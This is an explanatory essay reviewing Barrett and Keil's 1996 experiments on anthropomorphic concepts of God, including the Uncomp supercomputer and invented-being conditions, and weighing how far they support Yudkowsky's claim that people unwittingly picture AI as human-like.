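# Experiments on human-like ideas of God, and their use as evidence of bias in imagining AI

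## What are the God-concept experiments, and what do they have to do with AI?

The God-concept experiments are three studies of how people think about God. The psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil ran them with university students and published them in 1996 in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*. In the first study, the students listened to short recorded stories. In one, a boy swimming alone in a rocky river catches his leg between two rocks, thinks he will drown, and prays. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world when the boy starts to pray, but before long God pushes one of the rocks and the boy gets free.

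The story leaves open whether God had finished with the other prayer by then. Many listeners assumed that God had, and later reported this as part of the story. But when the experimenters asked directly, nearly all the students agreed that God can do many mental things at once.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI and was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, brought the experiments into the debate about AI in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). One of Barrett and Keil's comparison groups had heard the same stories with a fictional supercomputer, Uncomp, in God's place. Those listeners also made errors that treated it as human-like, though fewer than those who heard about God. In his draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) concluded that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still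 picture it as human-like when they imagine what it will do, without intending to or noticing.

Three questions determine whether the story of the drowning boy supports that conclusion. Are the experiments sound, so that the errors show how people think of God and not just how they read stories? Do the findings also apply to AI? And would a human-like picture of AI be wrong, given that people can reach a correct picture through bias?

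People still make this charge. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces misconceptions about AI to two opposite errors. One is expecting an AI to hate people as a human enemy would, and the other is expecting a mere machine that misunderstands its instructions.

### Kinds of anthropomorphism

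Anthropomorphism means attributing human properties to something that is not human. Some people who write about AI risk make error part of the definition. The entry at GreaterWrong, a mirror of the rationalist forum LessWrong, defines anthropomorphism as the error of reading distinctly human traits into nonhuman processes. Under that definition, calling a picture of AI anthropomorphic assumes that the picture is wrong. The philosopher Mike Dacey is more careful in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, which is about animals. He treats anthropomorphism as a shortcut of unconscious folk psychology (the everyday understanding of other minds) that probably leads to errors in many cases, though not all, and only testing can show which. The neutral sense is better for judging the experiments because it leaves open whether a human-like picture is accurate.

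The word also covers properties that have little to do with one another. At least five kinds need separating.

| Kind | Human property | Example | In the 1996 recall statements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Having a body and sensing through it | God knows that a girl rescued a bird because God saw her do it | Yes |
| Spatial | Being in one place and moving to others | God has already left the cave when a lost woman wakes | Yes |
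| Attentional | Doing or noticing one thing at a time | God stops helping an angel with a crossword in order to answer a prayer | Yes |
| Emotional | Feeling as people feel | A computer program in a film shows disgust | No |
| Motivational | Wanting what people want | An insect-like alien desires a human woman | No |

The examples of emotion and desire come from Yudkowsky's chapter. In the film *The Matrix*, the program Agent Smith is at first cool and expressionless, but when he vents his disgust with humanity while interrogating a human, his face shows the universal human expression of disgust. Covers of old science-fiction magazines showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky infers that the artist treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, which any creature would respond to, and never asked what a giant insect would find attractive.

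Barrett and Keil tested only statements about movement, location, the need for senses and their limits, and the number of things God can do or attend to at once. In *Anthropomorphism in god concepts* (2011), Peter Westh, a scholar of religion at the University of Copenhagen, points out that only about half of these properties belong specifically to beings with minds. Being somewhere, moving about and doing one task at a time fit physical objects and living things just as well. Westh also notices that God already listens, watches and enjoys things in the stories. In one, a chef cooks a fine dinner and God enjoys the smell, so a listener who remembers God's enjoyment has remembered correctly. Because the experimenters had written these feelings into the stories, they could not learn from them whether people add human feelings to God unprompted.

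Picturing an AI as handling one request at a time is a mistake about its capacity, while expecting it to feel grateful, or to want what people want, is a mistake about its aims. Mistakes of the second kind worry Yudkowsky most, because he thinks the obvious path to catastrophe is a mistaken belief that an AI will be friendly.

In *Dimensional Structure of and Variation in Anthropomorphic Concepts of God*, Shaman, Saide and Richert (2018) asked 341 people whether God has various human psychological, biological and physical properties. The best-fitting statistical model had one general dimension of anthropomorphism and three narrower ones beneath it. This gives some support to the idea that different kinds of anthropomorphism share a common tendency, so evidence about one kind may tell us something about another. But the narrower dimensions do not always vary together. More religious participants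 were less inclined to give God a human-like mind, and earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that adults were more willing to give God psychological properties than biological or physical ones.

Shaman and colleagues divide the psychological kind further, into attributing agency, a mind, or a specifically human-like mind. Agency is self-propelled, goal-directed action. A mind also has beliefs, emotions and desires that drive the action, and a human-like mind can also do things such as forget or pretend. Someone who says a chess program is trying to win attributes agency to it, while someone who expects it to sulk after losing attributes a human-like mind to it.

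### What people profess and what they use

Shaman and colleagues asked people directly, so they measured a professed concept, which is what a person says God or another agent is like when asked. The 1996 experiments contrasted this with an everyday concept, the idea of the agent that a person seems to use when handling a story. Psychologists infer the everyday concept from people's mistakes because they can't observe it directly.

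There were reasons to expect the two to differ in the case of God. Jewish, Christian and Muslim theologians describe a being without limits of space or knowledge, whose existence is wholly unlike a human one. But believers speak of God's hand and of what God sees, and even a phrase like "Then God..." places a timeless being in time. Barrett and Keil wanted to know whether people only talk about God this way or also think of God this way.

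Not everyone professes the abstract version of God. Shtulman and Rattner (2018), in *Theories of God*, gave a questionnaire to 275 adults of various religious affiliations and found that they differed widely in how human-like a God they described. Those who described a more human-like God also understood other religious ideas more concretely. A person who professes a God with human limits and then remembers a story about God that way shows no discrepancy, so the interesting cases are people who deny those limits and then apply them.

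Barrett calls this pattern theological correctness. People give the official doctrine when asked directly but use a simpler, more human concept of God in other tasks. In 1996 the phrase referred mainly to a research problem. Direct questions draw out abstract theology, and people may hesitate to admit to a human-like God because the idea might seem childish. Three years later, Barrett's *Theological Correctness* made the phrase the centre of a general account in which one person holds several versions of the same concept, some of them contradictory, and the demands of the task largely determine which one the person uses. In a passage that Westh quotes, Barrett proposes that people rely on a basic, intuitive concept when they have to draw inferences quickly, and can use a more complicated one when they reflect slowly.

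The phrase "theological correctness" echoes "political correctness", and *Theological Correctness Part I*, an essay on the website of the American radio programme Philosophy Talk, develops the comparison. In its example, a teacher says that pupils of every race are equally likely to misbehave, but when something disappears from the supply closet, she suspects the pupils of colour first. On this view, she isn't pretending, but she also doesn't believe what she says in the straightforward way that people believe grass is green.

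Barrett and Keil also allowed for a harsher reading, on which some students have only the human-like concept and cover it with theological vocabulary on formal occasions. Reminding students of the concept they profess should make their handling of a story less human-like if that concept can influence how they think, and should change little if it can't.

### Guthrie and Boyer

Why would a human-like God lie underneath the doctrine in the first place? Two theories were on offer when Barrett and Keil wrote.

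The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie holds that religion is anthropomorphism. He argues that people first interpret anything new or ambiguous as human, and give up that interpretation only when the evidence goes against it. His explanation is evolutionary. Nothing around people matters more to them than other people, and a false alarm does much less harm than failing to notice someone. Guthrie makes the same point about seeing life where there is none, since mistaking a boulder for a bear is far safer than mistaking a bear for a boulder. If he is right, students should automatically picture God as human-like, and do the same with an unfamiliar computer. Barrett and Keil wrote that their results could be read this way, but warned that the existence of such a general and fundamental bias still needed empirical support.

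Pascal Boyer, an anthropologist who applied his theory to the ghosts and ancestors of the Fang people of Cameroon, argues that people sort the world into kinds and have expectations about each. For example, they expect a being with a mind to want things, notice things and communicate. According to Boyer, a religious idea spreads when it keeps most of the expectations about a kind of thing and breaks a few. An idea that broke none would be too dull to pass on, and one that broke too many would be hard to keep coherent or reason with. The God of Western theology does not fit this theory easily, because theologians place God outside every ordinary kind, which leaves no expectations to keep or break. To address this, Barrett and Keil suggested applying the theory only to the everyday concept of God. While following a story, people treat God as one more being with a mind, and the most familiar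 example of such a being is a human.

The theories differ on which human properties people project. In a later book, which Westh quotes, Boyer objected to Guthrie that the only feature people always project onto gods and spirits is a mind, rather than human features in general. Applied to AI, Guthrie's account implies that strangeness alone should be enough to make people picture a system as human-like, while on Boyer's account this would depend largely on whether people class the system as something with a mind.

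### Why the experimenters used stories

Both theories concern assumptions that people make without noticing, and a questionnaire is a poor way to find those. Barrett and Keil therefore adapted a method from research on language. Bransford and McCarrell (1974), in *A sketch of a cognitive approach to comprehension*, had argued that people understand a sentence by using general knowledge and context to construct a situation that would make sense of it. Pearson, Hansen and Gordon (1979), in *The Effect of Background Knowledge on Young Children's Comprehension*, report that when Bransford and McCarrell gave people ambiguous passages with a theme, either a peace march or a spaceship landing, people tended to recall statements that suited their theme. Westh reports from the same work by Bransford and McCarrell that a title can greatly improve recall of an obscure story, but only if people get it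 beforehand. That suggests that background knowledge has much of its effect while people are taking the story in.

Bransford and McCarrell knew which theme each person had and studied how it affected memory. Barrett and Keil reasoned in the opposite direction, trying to infer from memory errors what idea of God each listener had supplied.

The drowning-boy story shows the procedure. Listeners hear the story, which is about a hundred words long, too long for most people to remember word for word. They then answer three short questions, about who the main character was and the likely sex and age of the author, which delay recall and make them think about the story as a whole. Next, they hear a series of statements and mark whether each piece of information was in the story. They have only about two seconds to answer each one, so that they rely on their general picture of the events. Some statements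 are base items, which concern the story's ordinary facts, such as "The boy was swimming alone." These measure how much listeners misremember in general. Others are God items, which imply a human limit and never appeared in the story, such as "God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy." The right answer to a God item is always "no", whatever God can or cannot do. An all-powerful God could answer prayers one after another, but that claim isn't in the story, so a listener who answers "yes" has added it.

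Barrett and Keil also supposed that most everyday thinking about God happens in casual, story-like talk and seldom in statements of doctrine, so a story task should come closer to the concept people use in daily life. They had some evidence that the method could detect differences between people. Barrett and B. VanOrman had used it in an earlier study with two groups of Christians, and those who worship with images of God anthropomorphised God more than those who do not.

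A wrong "yes" shows that the listener added something to the story, but it doesn't show where the addition came from. It might come from a lasting idea of God, a habit that people apply to any story character, or something suggestive in the wording. Bransford and McCarrell did not have this problem because they had supplied the themes. To tell these sources apart, Barrett and Keil needed listeners who heard nearly the same stories about a character other than God, which is why their study included stories about a supercomputer.

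## What happened when students recalled stories about God?

Barrett and Keil recruited 52 student volunteers for the listening task and divided them at random into three groups. Twenty-two heard the eight stories about God (Study 1A), 15 heard the same stories after writing about their own idea of God (Study 1C), and the other 15 heard a version with a computer in God's place (Study 1B). The students were 17 to 28 years old. They included Bahá'ís, Buddhists, Catholics, Protestants, Hindus and Jews, and many said they were atheists or agnostics.

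Some of the students were nonbelievers, though accounts of the experiments sometimes leave them out. The Philosophy Talk essay on theological correctness, for example, describes all the participants as members of religions that profess an all-powerful, all-knowing God, and draws a conclusion about religious believers. But Barrett and Keil told the students to answer the questionnaire from their own concept of God, assuming that God exists. An atheist can do that in roughly the way that anyone can answer questions about Sherlock Holmes. The experimenters saw no obvious difference between theists and nontheists, so the errors may not depend on faith. Including atheists does make it harder to find the idea of God that people use in daily life, which was one of the experimenters' aims, because many atheists seldom use one.

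### What the students professed and what they remembered

On the questionnaire, the students described a God with almost no human limits. Of the 18 who completed both the questionnaire and the stories, 17 (94.4%) said God knows everything. Just as many said God can read minds, and just as many said God can do several mental activities at once. Everyone who answered said God does not need to be near something to see or hear it. When asked where God is, three quarters said everywhere, most of the rest said nowhere, and nobody said God is in one place at a time.

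The group shrank from 22 to 18 because the plan changed. Barrett and Keil had meant to give half the students the questionnaire first and half the stories first. After seven students in each order, those who began with the questionnaire seemed to make fewer mistakes about God, so the remaining eight all heard the stories first. Four of those eight left before finishing the questionnaire.

The students correctly answered 86.2% of the base items (about 38 of 44), such as whether the bird's nest was in an oak tree, but only 38.8% of the God items (about 8.5 of 22). In the other 61.2% of their answers to God items, they reported a human limit that was not in the story. In one story, God is listening to two birds sing beside an airport when a jet lands so loudly that the birds can't hear each other. God listens to the jet until its engines stop, but is never described as unable to hear the birds.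 A student who remembers that God couldn't hear them has given God something like human hearing.

A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times if the two kinds of item were equally easy to remember. Barrett and Keil also compared the 38.8% with guessing. Students who had no idea of God to draw on, or who found the stories completely ambiguous, would have answered "yes" or "no" at random and been right about half the time. Even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the students' average (roughly, the range of true averages that fit the data) was below that, at 47.9%. So the students leaned towards the human-like answer rather than just being unsure, although a habit of saying "yes" when in doubt would also lower the scores.

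The God items might also have been harder for reasons unrelated to God. A base item could contradict the story outright, as when a story about a girl rescuing a loudly chirping bird was followed by the statement that the bird had chirped quietly. A God item usually added something the story had left open, which is harder to catch. Barrett and Keil conceded that this could explain part of the gap, but argued that if it explained most of it, students who did well on the base items should also have done well on the God items. The correlation between the two scores was only .092, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is weak evidence because there were only 18 students. A correlation of .092 in a group that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.4 to .5, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relation.

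### Adjusted accuracy

Some people misremember everything, and a group with more of them would look as if it had a more human-like God. To allow for this, Barrett and Keil assumed that nobody can be expected to do better on God items than on base items, and calculated a score for each student:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy on God items ÷ accuracy on base items

A student who got 38 of the 44 base items right (86.4%) and 9 of the 22 God items right (40.9%) would have an adjusted accuracy of 40.9 ÷ 86.4, or about 47%. She would have answered a little under half as many God items correctly as we would expect from her memory for the ordinary facts. Another student who also got 9 God items right, but only 33 base items (75%), would have a higher adjusted accuracy of about 55%, because a generally poor memory accounts for more of his mistakes about God.

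Students who heard the God stories had an average adjusted accuracy of 45.1%. Westh subtracts this figure from 100% and concludes that students used a human-like concept of God in 54.9% of all instances. That isn't quite right, because adjusted accuracy is a ratio of two accuracies, not a share of answers. Students got 61.2% of the God items wrong.

It is also unclear which students the averages describe. Barrett and Keil give the same averages, 38.8% and 86.2%, for the 18 students who completed both tasks and for the 15 who heard the stories before seeing the questionnaire, whom they used for comparisons with the other groups. Only 11 students belonged to both sets, because the other four of the 15 never finished the questionnaire. The discrepancy is unlikely to matter much for a gap of 47 percentage points, but it could matter more for the smaller differences between groups.

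### Reflecting on God before the stories

Results from the students who happened to answer the questionnaire first had hinted that thinking about God beforehand improves the answers. Barrett and Keil tested this in Study 1C. They gave fifteen students ten minutes to write answers to five questions about God. Two of the questions were whether God can be in two places at the same time, and whether God can prevent a flood, work on a crossword puzzle and listen to a thousand people's prayers at once. The other three were whether God can act or perceive from a distance, perceive several things at once, and learn things without using senses. Then the students did the story task as before.

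The students who reflected first answered 47.3% of the God items correctly, compared with 38.8% for those who had not, a difference of just under two answers out of 22. Accuracy on base items did not differ between the groups, so the questions had not simply made people listen more carefully. Assuming equal accuracy on base items, Westh calculates an adjusted accuracy of 54.9%, up from 45.1%.

The improvement is probably real, but the groups were small and the first of Barrett and Keil's two tests only just supports it. That test counts the students whose scores fall outside the overlap between the groups, meaning those in the better group who beat everyone in the weaker group and those in the weaker group who scored below everyone in the better group. The count was seven, which Barrett and Keil report as a probability below .025. They also compared the groups item by item. Students who had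 reflected did better on 15 of the 22 God items and worse on five, with two ties, a result with a probability of .008. Both probabilities are one-sided, meaning that they allow only for a difference in the direction the experimenters predicted. Allowing for either direction doubles them, to about .05 and .016.

Reflection also helped some students much more than others. The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread around the average, was 20.6 percentage points in this group and 14.9 in the comparison group. Three students' answers to the question about God's senses suggest why. One wrote thoughtfully that God should not be limited to our five senses, but that an all-seeing God also cannot choose not to see something. This student got 90.9% of the God items right. Another wrote that such issues had never been foremost in their thoughts, and got 54.5%. A third only referred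 to an earlier answer, and got 27.3%.

Barrett and Keil picked these three to illustrate different kinds of participant, so they don't establish a trend. But they fit the experimenters' explanation of why the effect was modest. Some students had no clear concept of God, and some may not have taken the questions seriously. Others openly said they believed in a human-like God, and reminding them of it may have led them to make more errors.

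Since reflecting changed the answers, the errors can't have come entirely from the story task. Students' existing ideas of God must have had some influence. However, the five questions covered nearly the same properties as the God items and even mentioned a crossword puzzle, which also appears in one of the stories. Westh suggests that questions like these may also work by helping students guess what the whole task is about.

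### Reading the stories with no time limit

Barrett and Keil ran Study 2 to test whether the students had understood the stories correctly and distorted them only later, when they had two seconds to search their memories. They recruited 81 college students and gave them printed copies of the stories and recall statements. These students could look back at the text, take as long as they liked and change their answers.

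The experimenters divided these students into five groups of about 16. Three groups read about God, one read about Superman, and one read about invented beings with God-like powers. The group that read about the invented beings made far fewer errors than any other.

| Condition | What was different | Average adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Superman | Superman took God's place in the stories | 46.1% |
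| Nonhuman God | Instruction to think of God as "radically different from a human" | 55.9% |
| God | Freedom to think of God in any way | 62.2% |
| Survey God | Students first rated whether God has various unlimited powers | 76.6% |

The Superman stories show how many errors to expect when a hero has a body and a location. These stories don't mention his limits either, so "no" is still the right answer, but readers have good reason to assume those limits. If students think of God quite differently from Superman, they should make far fewer errors about God.

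They made somewhat fewer, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Five groups make ten possible pairs, and the more pairs one compares, the more likely it is that at least one will differ by chance. Barrett and Keil therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below .005 instead of the usual .05. Among the four groups in the table, the only significant difference was that students who had taken the survey about God did better than students who read about Superman (p = .0011).

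Barrett and Keil concluded that students treated God no differently from Superman unless the survey had prompted them to think of God's powers. The experiment found no statistically significant difference between the two, but it was too small to show that there was none. Judging by the spread of the scores, two of these groups had to differ by roughly 20 to 26 percentage points to pass the corrected test, and God and Superman differed by 16.

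The same caution applies to the survey. Students who took it scored 14 points higher than those who only read about God, and the published averages and spreads imply a p-value of about .04 for that difference. The difference would have been significant on an ordinary test but fell well short of significance on the corrected one. The survey group scored significantly higher than the students who had only listened in Study 1A, but those two groups also differed in whether they had the text in front of them.

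The instruction to think of God as radically different from a human did not help. That group did slightly worse than the group with no instruction, though the difference could easily be due to chance. One possible reason is that the instruction only described what God is not like and included no specific power to keep in mind while reading. The survey listed the powers one by one, and the experimenters told students they could use their survey ratings during the task.

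Most students in the survey group also agreed that God has those powers. On average they agreed with 80% of the seven that mattered for the stories, and 10 of the 15 students agreed with at least six. But those who agreed more strongly did not do noticeably better on the stories, even though they read them straight after the survey. The correlation between agreement and performance was .131, which is indistinguishable from zero in a group this small.

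Barrett and Keil concluded that the errors in the first study arose while students were taking the stories in, rather than from memory, because students still made such errors with the text in view. This is probably right about most of the errors. But adjusted accuracy for the God stories was 45.1% when students listened and 62.2% when they read. The experimenters did not find this improvement significant, and again the groups were small. Haste and forgetting may still have added some errors in the first study.

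The result is also a problem for Barrett's later proposal that people rely on the simpler concept when they have to think quickly. Westh points out that the students in Study 2 were under no time pressure and still gave God human limits. If the story task is more demanding than a questionnaire, it can't be mainly because of time pressure.

### Retelling the stories

Until this point, every error had been a "yes" to a statement the experimenters had written, and a student might never have imagined God walking away from the cave until they suggested it. Barrett and Keil ran Study 3, which they describe as preliminary, to find out whether people add such details unprompted. They gave 13 new participants four of the stories in print and asked them to rewrite each one in their own words. Participants could add or leave out details to clarify the original and preserve its meaning. They had no time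 limit and saw no recall statements.

Two scorers then looked for additions that implied human limits, additions that made God's lack of limits clearer, and factual mistakes. They agreed on 94.9% of their judgments and settled the others by discussion.

The paraphrases mostly stayed very close to the original stories, but 26 of the 52 added human limits to God, and 12 of the 13 participants did this at least once. One person wrote of the airport story that "the noise was so loud God couldn't hear the birds". Only two paraphrases, both by the same participant, added details that made God less human-like, and four contained factual mistakes.

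Some additions were very slight. In the story about the chef whose dinner God enjoys smelling, a sewer line breaks and the chef complains that he can no longer smell his cooking. One participant wrote that the stench was so bad that "they" could no longer enjoy the meal, which implied that it had affected God too. Another participant went much further and turned God into a homeless man, the president of a major corporation and a local Aboriginal person in different stories, but called God an unthinkable force in one story.

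These paraphrases are the best evidence that the students weren't merely in the habit of saying "yes", because paraphrasing involved no yes-or-no questions. They also show people adding human limits while the original text was in front of them. But no comparison group retold stories about Superman or a computer, so we can't tell how many of the additions had to do with God in particular. Not all of the additions clearly express the writer's own view, either. One participant remarked that the drowning-boy story suggests God can't listen to more than one prayer at a time but gets to each eventually, much as Santa Claus reaches every house in one night. That is a comment on the story, and the writer may have believed something else about God.

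### One idea of God or two?

Barrett and Keil concluded that people have at least two parallel concepts of God, one professed and one everyday, which may be incompatible. In the everyday concept, God is a superhuman being who can perceive things from an enormous distance but has to travel from place to place, though he does so very quickly. They suggested that the God of many people today is not so different from Zeus.

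Barrett and Keil thought that people keep a second concept of God, which contradicts the first, because a timeless being who does everything at once may be too hard to follow through a story. People already expect physical objects to be in one place at a time and to move along continuous paths. They may also picture minds as attending to one thing and then the next. Treating God as an object with a mind lets a listener use all of these expectations without extra effort.

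This would also change how psychologists describe children's religious development. They had usually held that children start with a concrete, human-like concept of God and replace it with an abstract one by adolescence. If university students still use the concrete concept when they follow a story, perhaps part of growing up is learning when not to use it.

The evidence is mixed for the harsher reading, that the official concept is hollow and some students have only the human-like one. Reflecting on God improved recall a little, which shouldn't happen if the official concept were hollow for everyone. But the students in Study 2 who agreed most strongly with the official description read the stories no better than the others. It is quite possible that the official concept influences how some people think, like the student who thought hard about God's senses, but has hardly any influence on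 people who had never considered the question. As Barrett and Keil acknowledge, reflection may have improved recall either because the students held back their human-like concept or because they revised it.

The essay at Philosophy Talk argues against a similar view, that professed belief is pretence. Its evidence is the writer's memory of reciting the Apostles' Creed every Sunday in a congregation that seemed sincere. This is a good reply to the charge of dishonesty, but not to the charge that the concept is hollow, since people can sincerely repeat a description they can't use.

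In their abstract, Barrett and Keil also write that students distorted the stories without being aware of it. They never asked students whether they had noticed, but inferred this because students reported the additions as part of the story. The inference is reasonable for the recall task, where a student who knew that a detail was new should have answered "no". It is less secure for the paraphrases, because the instructions allowed students to add details on purpose.

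Barrett and Keil set several limits on their conclusions. All the stories feature a God who acts in the world and deals with people, so anyone who doesn't think of God that way might respond differently. The samples were too small and religiously mixed to compare religious groups. Barrett and Keil also drew no firm conclusions about particular properties of God, and they reported accuracy for all 22 God items together. Overall, the students' answers fit a human-like God better than the God of the theologians, but the totals don't show whether students mainly pictured a body that has to be somewhere or a mind that can attend to only one thing at a time.

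## What happened when God was replaced by a computer or an invented being?

The wording of the stories might have caused the errors about God, since it could lead listeners to picture any character as human-like. To test this, Barrett and Keil replaced God with a fictional supercomputer in the listening task (Study 1B) and with three invented beings in the reading task (Study 2). If the wording alone caused the errors, students should make as many errors about any character with the same powers, but Barrett and Keil predicted that they would make fewer.

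### Uncomp

The supercomputer, Uncomp, had to be able to do what God does in the stories, but it also had to be new to the students so that they would have no existing idea of it. The experimenters therefore read them a description of it aloud twice before the task.

Uncomp exists in the year 4093. The United Nations built it to help keep the peace and do good in the world. It consists entirely of pairs of microscopic disks, which cover every square centimetre of the earth. One disk in each pair is a sensor, with abilities roughly like the human senses, except that it can detect things it isn't touching. The sensors also pick up heat, electrical activity and chemical activity, so Uncomp can tell what people are doing without seeing or hearing them, and can read minds by tracking the brain's electrical activity. The other disk is an effector, which uses electromagnetic and antigravity emissions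 to move objects from a distance. Uncomp can also affect how people think and feel.

Uncomp's disks do not move. It has no central processor, so it has no single location and can do many things in different places at once. Its ethics and emotions programs both run across the whole network at once. The emotions were probably included to make the stories work, since a character in God's role has to be pleased when a girl rescues a bird and enjoy the smell of a good dinner. But because students already knew that Uncomp had emotions, the experiment can't show whether people attribute emotions to a computer unprompted.

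After hearing the description, the 15 students took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz on it. Fourteen answered every question correctly, and the experimenters corrected the other student's single mistake. The students then heard the same eight stories as the God group, with small changes. People in trouble called to Uncomp instead of praying, and Uncomp helped a United Nations delegate, rather than an angel, with a crossword. Nobody told these students that the research was about ideas of God.

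Students who heard about Uncomp made fewer human-like errors than those who heard about God. They answered 49.1% of the God items correctly (with Uncomp's name in place of God's), compared with 38.8% in the God group. Their accuracy on base items was 81.5%, slightly below the God group's 86.2%, so they had not simply listened more carefully. Adjusted accuracy was 59.9% for Uncomp and 45.1% for God.

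Barrett and Keil concluded from these figures that the stories' language could not be the only cause of the errors about God, since the same stories produced fewer errors about Uncomp. They also concluded that students still treated Uncomp as human-like much of the time. Some students remembered the stories as saying that Uncomp moved, although they had heard that it doesn't move and had shown on the quiz that they knew this.

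### How large is the difference between God and Uncomp?

The difference in accuracy on God items is about two answers out of 20, and each group had only 15 students. Barrett and Keil do not report how widely the Uncomp scores varied. If those scores varied about as much as the scores for God, a 95% confidence interval for the true difference would run from just below zero to about 21 percentage points.

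The difference only just passed the experimenters' own tests. The first test counted the scores outside the overlap between the groups. The count was again seven, roughly the lowest number that passes. The second test compared the groups item by item. The Uncomp group did better on 15 of the 20 items and worse on four, with one tie (z = 1.977, one-sided p = .024, two-sided p about .048). The item-by-item test is also limited evidence that new students would show the same difference, because the same 15 people answered every item. A few unusually careful listeners could have raised the scores on many items at once.

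The experimenters also compared both the Uncomp group and the group that reflected on God with the same 15 God listeners. If those 15 happened to do unusually badly, both of the other groups would look better than they should. The experimenters corrected for multiple comparisons in Study 2 but report no such correction here. Correcting for just these two comparisons would lower the usual significance threshold from .05 to .025, and the two-sided result for Uncomp would not meet it.

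Barrett and Keil dropped two of the 22 God items from the Uncomp analysis because they concerned the character's location, which the description of Uncomp had already given. But the figure of 38.8% for God is the same one they give for all 22 items, so it may include the two they dropped. If it does, removing them could change the comparison. The gap of about 10 points would shrink to about 6 if the God listeners had got both items wrong every time, and grow to about 16 if they had always got both right.

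Adjusting for base items also makes the gap look larger. The Uncomp group remembered the ordinary facts slightly less well, so the adjustment discounts more of its errors. If the Uncomp group had matched the God group's accuracy on base items, its adjusted accuracy would have been about 57% instead of 59.9%.

The difference may not be due to chance, since it goes in the direction the experimenters predicted and appears on most of the items. But it is weak evidence that people think of God as more human-like than a supercomputer, and it gives no reliable estimate of how much more.

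### Did students picture Uncomp as human-like?

The claim that students treated Uncomp as human-like depends on how badly they did on the God items, not on the comparison with God. The Uncomp group scored 49.1%, almost exactly what guessing "yes" or "no" would produce, so it showed no overall lean towards the human-like answer. This result is weaker than the one for God, where the group scored clearly below the guessing level.

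Barrett and Keil relied instead on the statistically significant gap of 32 percentage points between the God items and the base items. They also argued that students who had just learned what Uncomp could do should have scored much higher than 49.1%. Both points show that something went wrong, but students who had lost track of the description might have guessed. The average could also combine students who kept the description in mind with students who consistently pictured something human-like. Without individual scores, we can't tell these possibilities apart.

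Some of the wrong answers may also have had little to do with picturing a human. In one God item, God was pleased by seeing the girl put the bird in its nest. This counts as human-like because God should not need to see something to know about it. But Uncomp has sensors, which the students had heard work roughly like sight, so a student who thought Uncomp had seen the girl was adding to the story without contradicting the description. Similarly, a student who thought Uncomp stopped working on the crossword to help someone else may have been picturing a person, or just an ordinary computer that was slow at doing two things at once.

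The students who recalled Uncomp moving are better evidence, because they contradicted something they had recently known. But Barrett and Keil don't say how many students did this, and many nonhuman things also move.

### Mog, Beebo and Swek

The other replacements for God were Mog, Beebo and Swek, whom Barrett and Keil introduced as beings from another dimension who can have some contact with our world. Seventeen students read about them in Study 2. Mog and Beebo each replaced God in three stories, and Swek in two. Barrett and Keil used three beings instead of one so that students could more easily keep track of each being's powers.

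Mog has no location, so it makes no sense to say that it moves. It can always see, hear, taste, touch and smell everything, can take in several sources without mixing them up, and can pay attention to any number of things at once. Beebo also has no location and no limits on attention, and can move objects and affect people's thoughts and emotions. Swek can read minds and various forms of energy, so it knows what is going on without using senses. Unlike the other two, Swek can have a location if it wishes, though it has no solid body.

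Like the other groups in Study 2, these students had the stories in front of them. They could also look back at the descriptions of the three beings whenever they wanted.

The errors nearly disappeared when students read about the invented beings Mog, Beebo and Swek instead of God. These students averaged 92.5% adjusted accuracy, compared with 62.2% for those who read about God without any special preparation. They did significantly better than every other group in Study 2, even after correction for multiple comparisons. The closest group, which had first rated whether God has various unlimited powers, averaged 76.6% (p = .0046, just inside the corrected threshold of .005). Some students who read about the invented beings got every God item right but made mistakes on base items, which happened in no other group.

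The results for the invented beings are much stronger evidence than the Uncomp result that the wording does not force people to picture the character as human-like, because students read almost the same stories and mostly rejected the human-like statements. The results also bear on whether God items are harder than base items. Students who read about the invented beings got 85.6% of the God items right and 92.6% of the base items, a difference of only about one and a half items. Barrett and Keil thought this gap might come from both the subtlety of the items and some human-like bias.

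However, the descriptions gave these students a second way to get the God items right. A student who knows that Mog has no location can reject a statement that Mog left the cave without checking whether the story says so. The experimenters had also told the students to try to keep the beings' unusual characteristics in mind while reading. Westh regards the descriptions as strong cues to read the stories in a non-human way. So the result shows that people with good reminders can resist any human-like suggestions in the stories, but it doesn't show that the stories contain no such suggestions.

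Barrett and Keil warned against concluding that people could easily learn to follow stories about such beings at normal speed, because the readers in their experiment had time to reflect and revise their first reactions. They concluded that it is very difficult to avoid picturing them as human-like, but possible in some situations.

### Why did the two replacements have such different results?

Adjusted accuracy was 59.9% for Uncomp and 92.5% for the invented beings, but the two groups did very different tasks.

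| | Uncomp | Mog, Beebo and Swek |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 15 | 17 |
| Stories | Heard once | Printed and in view |
| Description of the character | Heard twice before the stories | Printed and available throughout |
| Time to answer | About two seconds per statement | No limit, with changes allowed |
| Kind of character | A physical machine, with an account of how it works | Beings from another dimension, with no account of how they work |
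| Number of characters | One in all eight stories | Three, each in two or three stories |
| God items correct | 49.1% | 85.6% |
| Base items correct | 81.5% | 92.6% |

Any of these differences could have raised accuracy. Reading the stories probably accounts for part of the improvement, because adjusted accuracy for God was also 17 points higher among students who read them than among those who listened. That difference was not statistically significant, however. If reading had helped the Uncomp group by the same amount, its adjusted accuracy would have been about 77%, still well below the score for the invented beings. This is a rough estimate, since reading might help more with one character than with another. The experimenters did not test a group that read about Uncomp with the description in view, which would have shown whether the kind of character made a difference.

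Differences between the descriptions may also matter. The students who heard about Uncomp had to follow an account of disks, emissions and electrical links, then work out what it implied for each story. The descriptions of Mog, Beebo and Swek mostly stated the implications directly, such as that Swek is never distracted. This would have made it much easier to spot that a statement like "Swek stopped helping the angel" did not fit the description.

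In discussing the first study, Barrett and Keil suggested that one explanation for the Uncomp errors was that students may have changed their idea of Uncomp as they went along. Uncomp was new to them, so their idea of it was not very stable, and each story and recall statement might have made it more human. If so, errors about Uncomp should have become more common in the later stories, relative to errors in the same stories about God. Barrett and Keil did not report results story by story, and they said their data could not settle the question.

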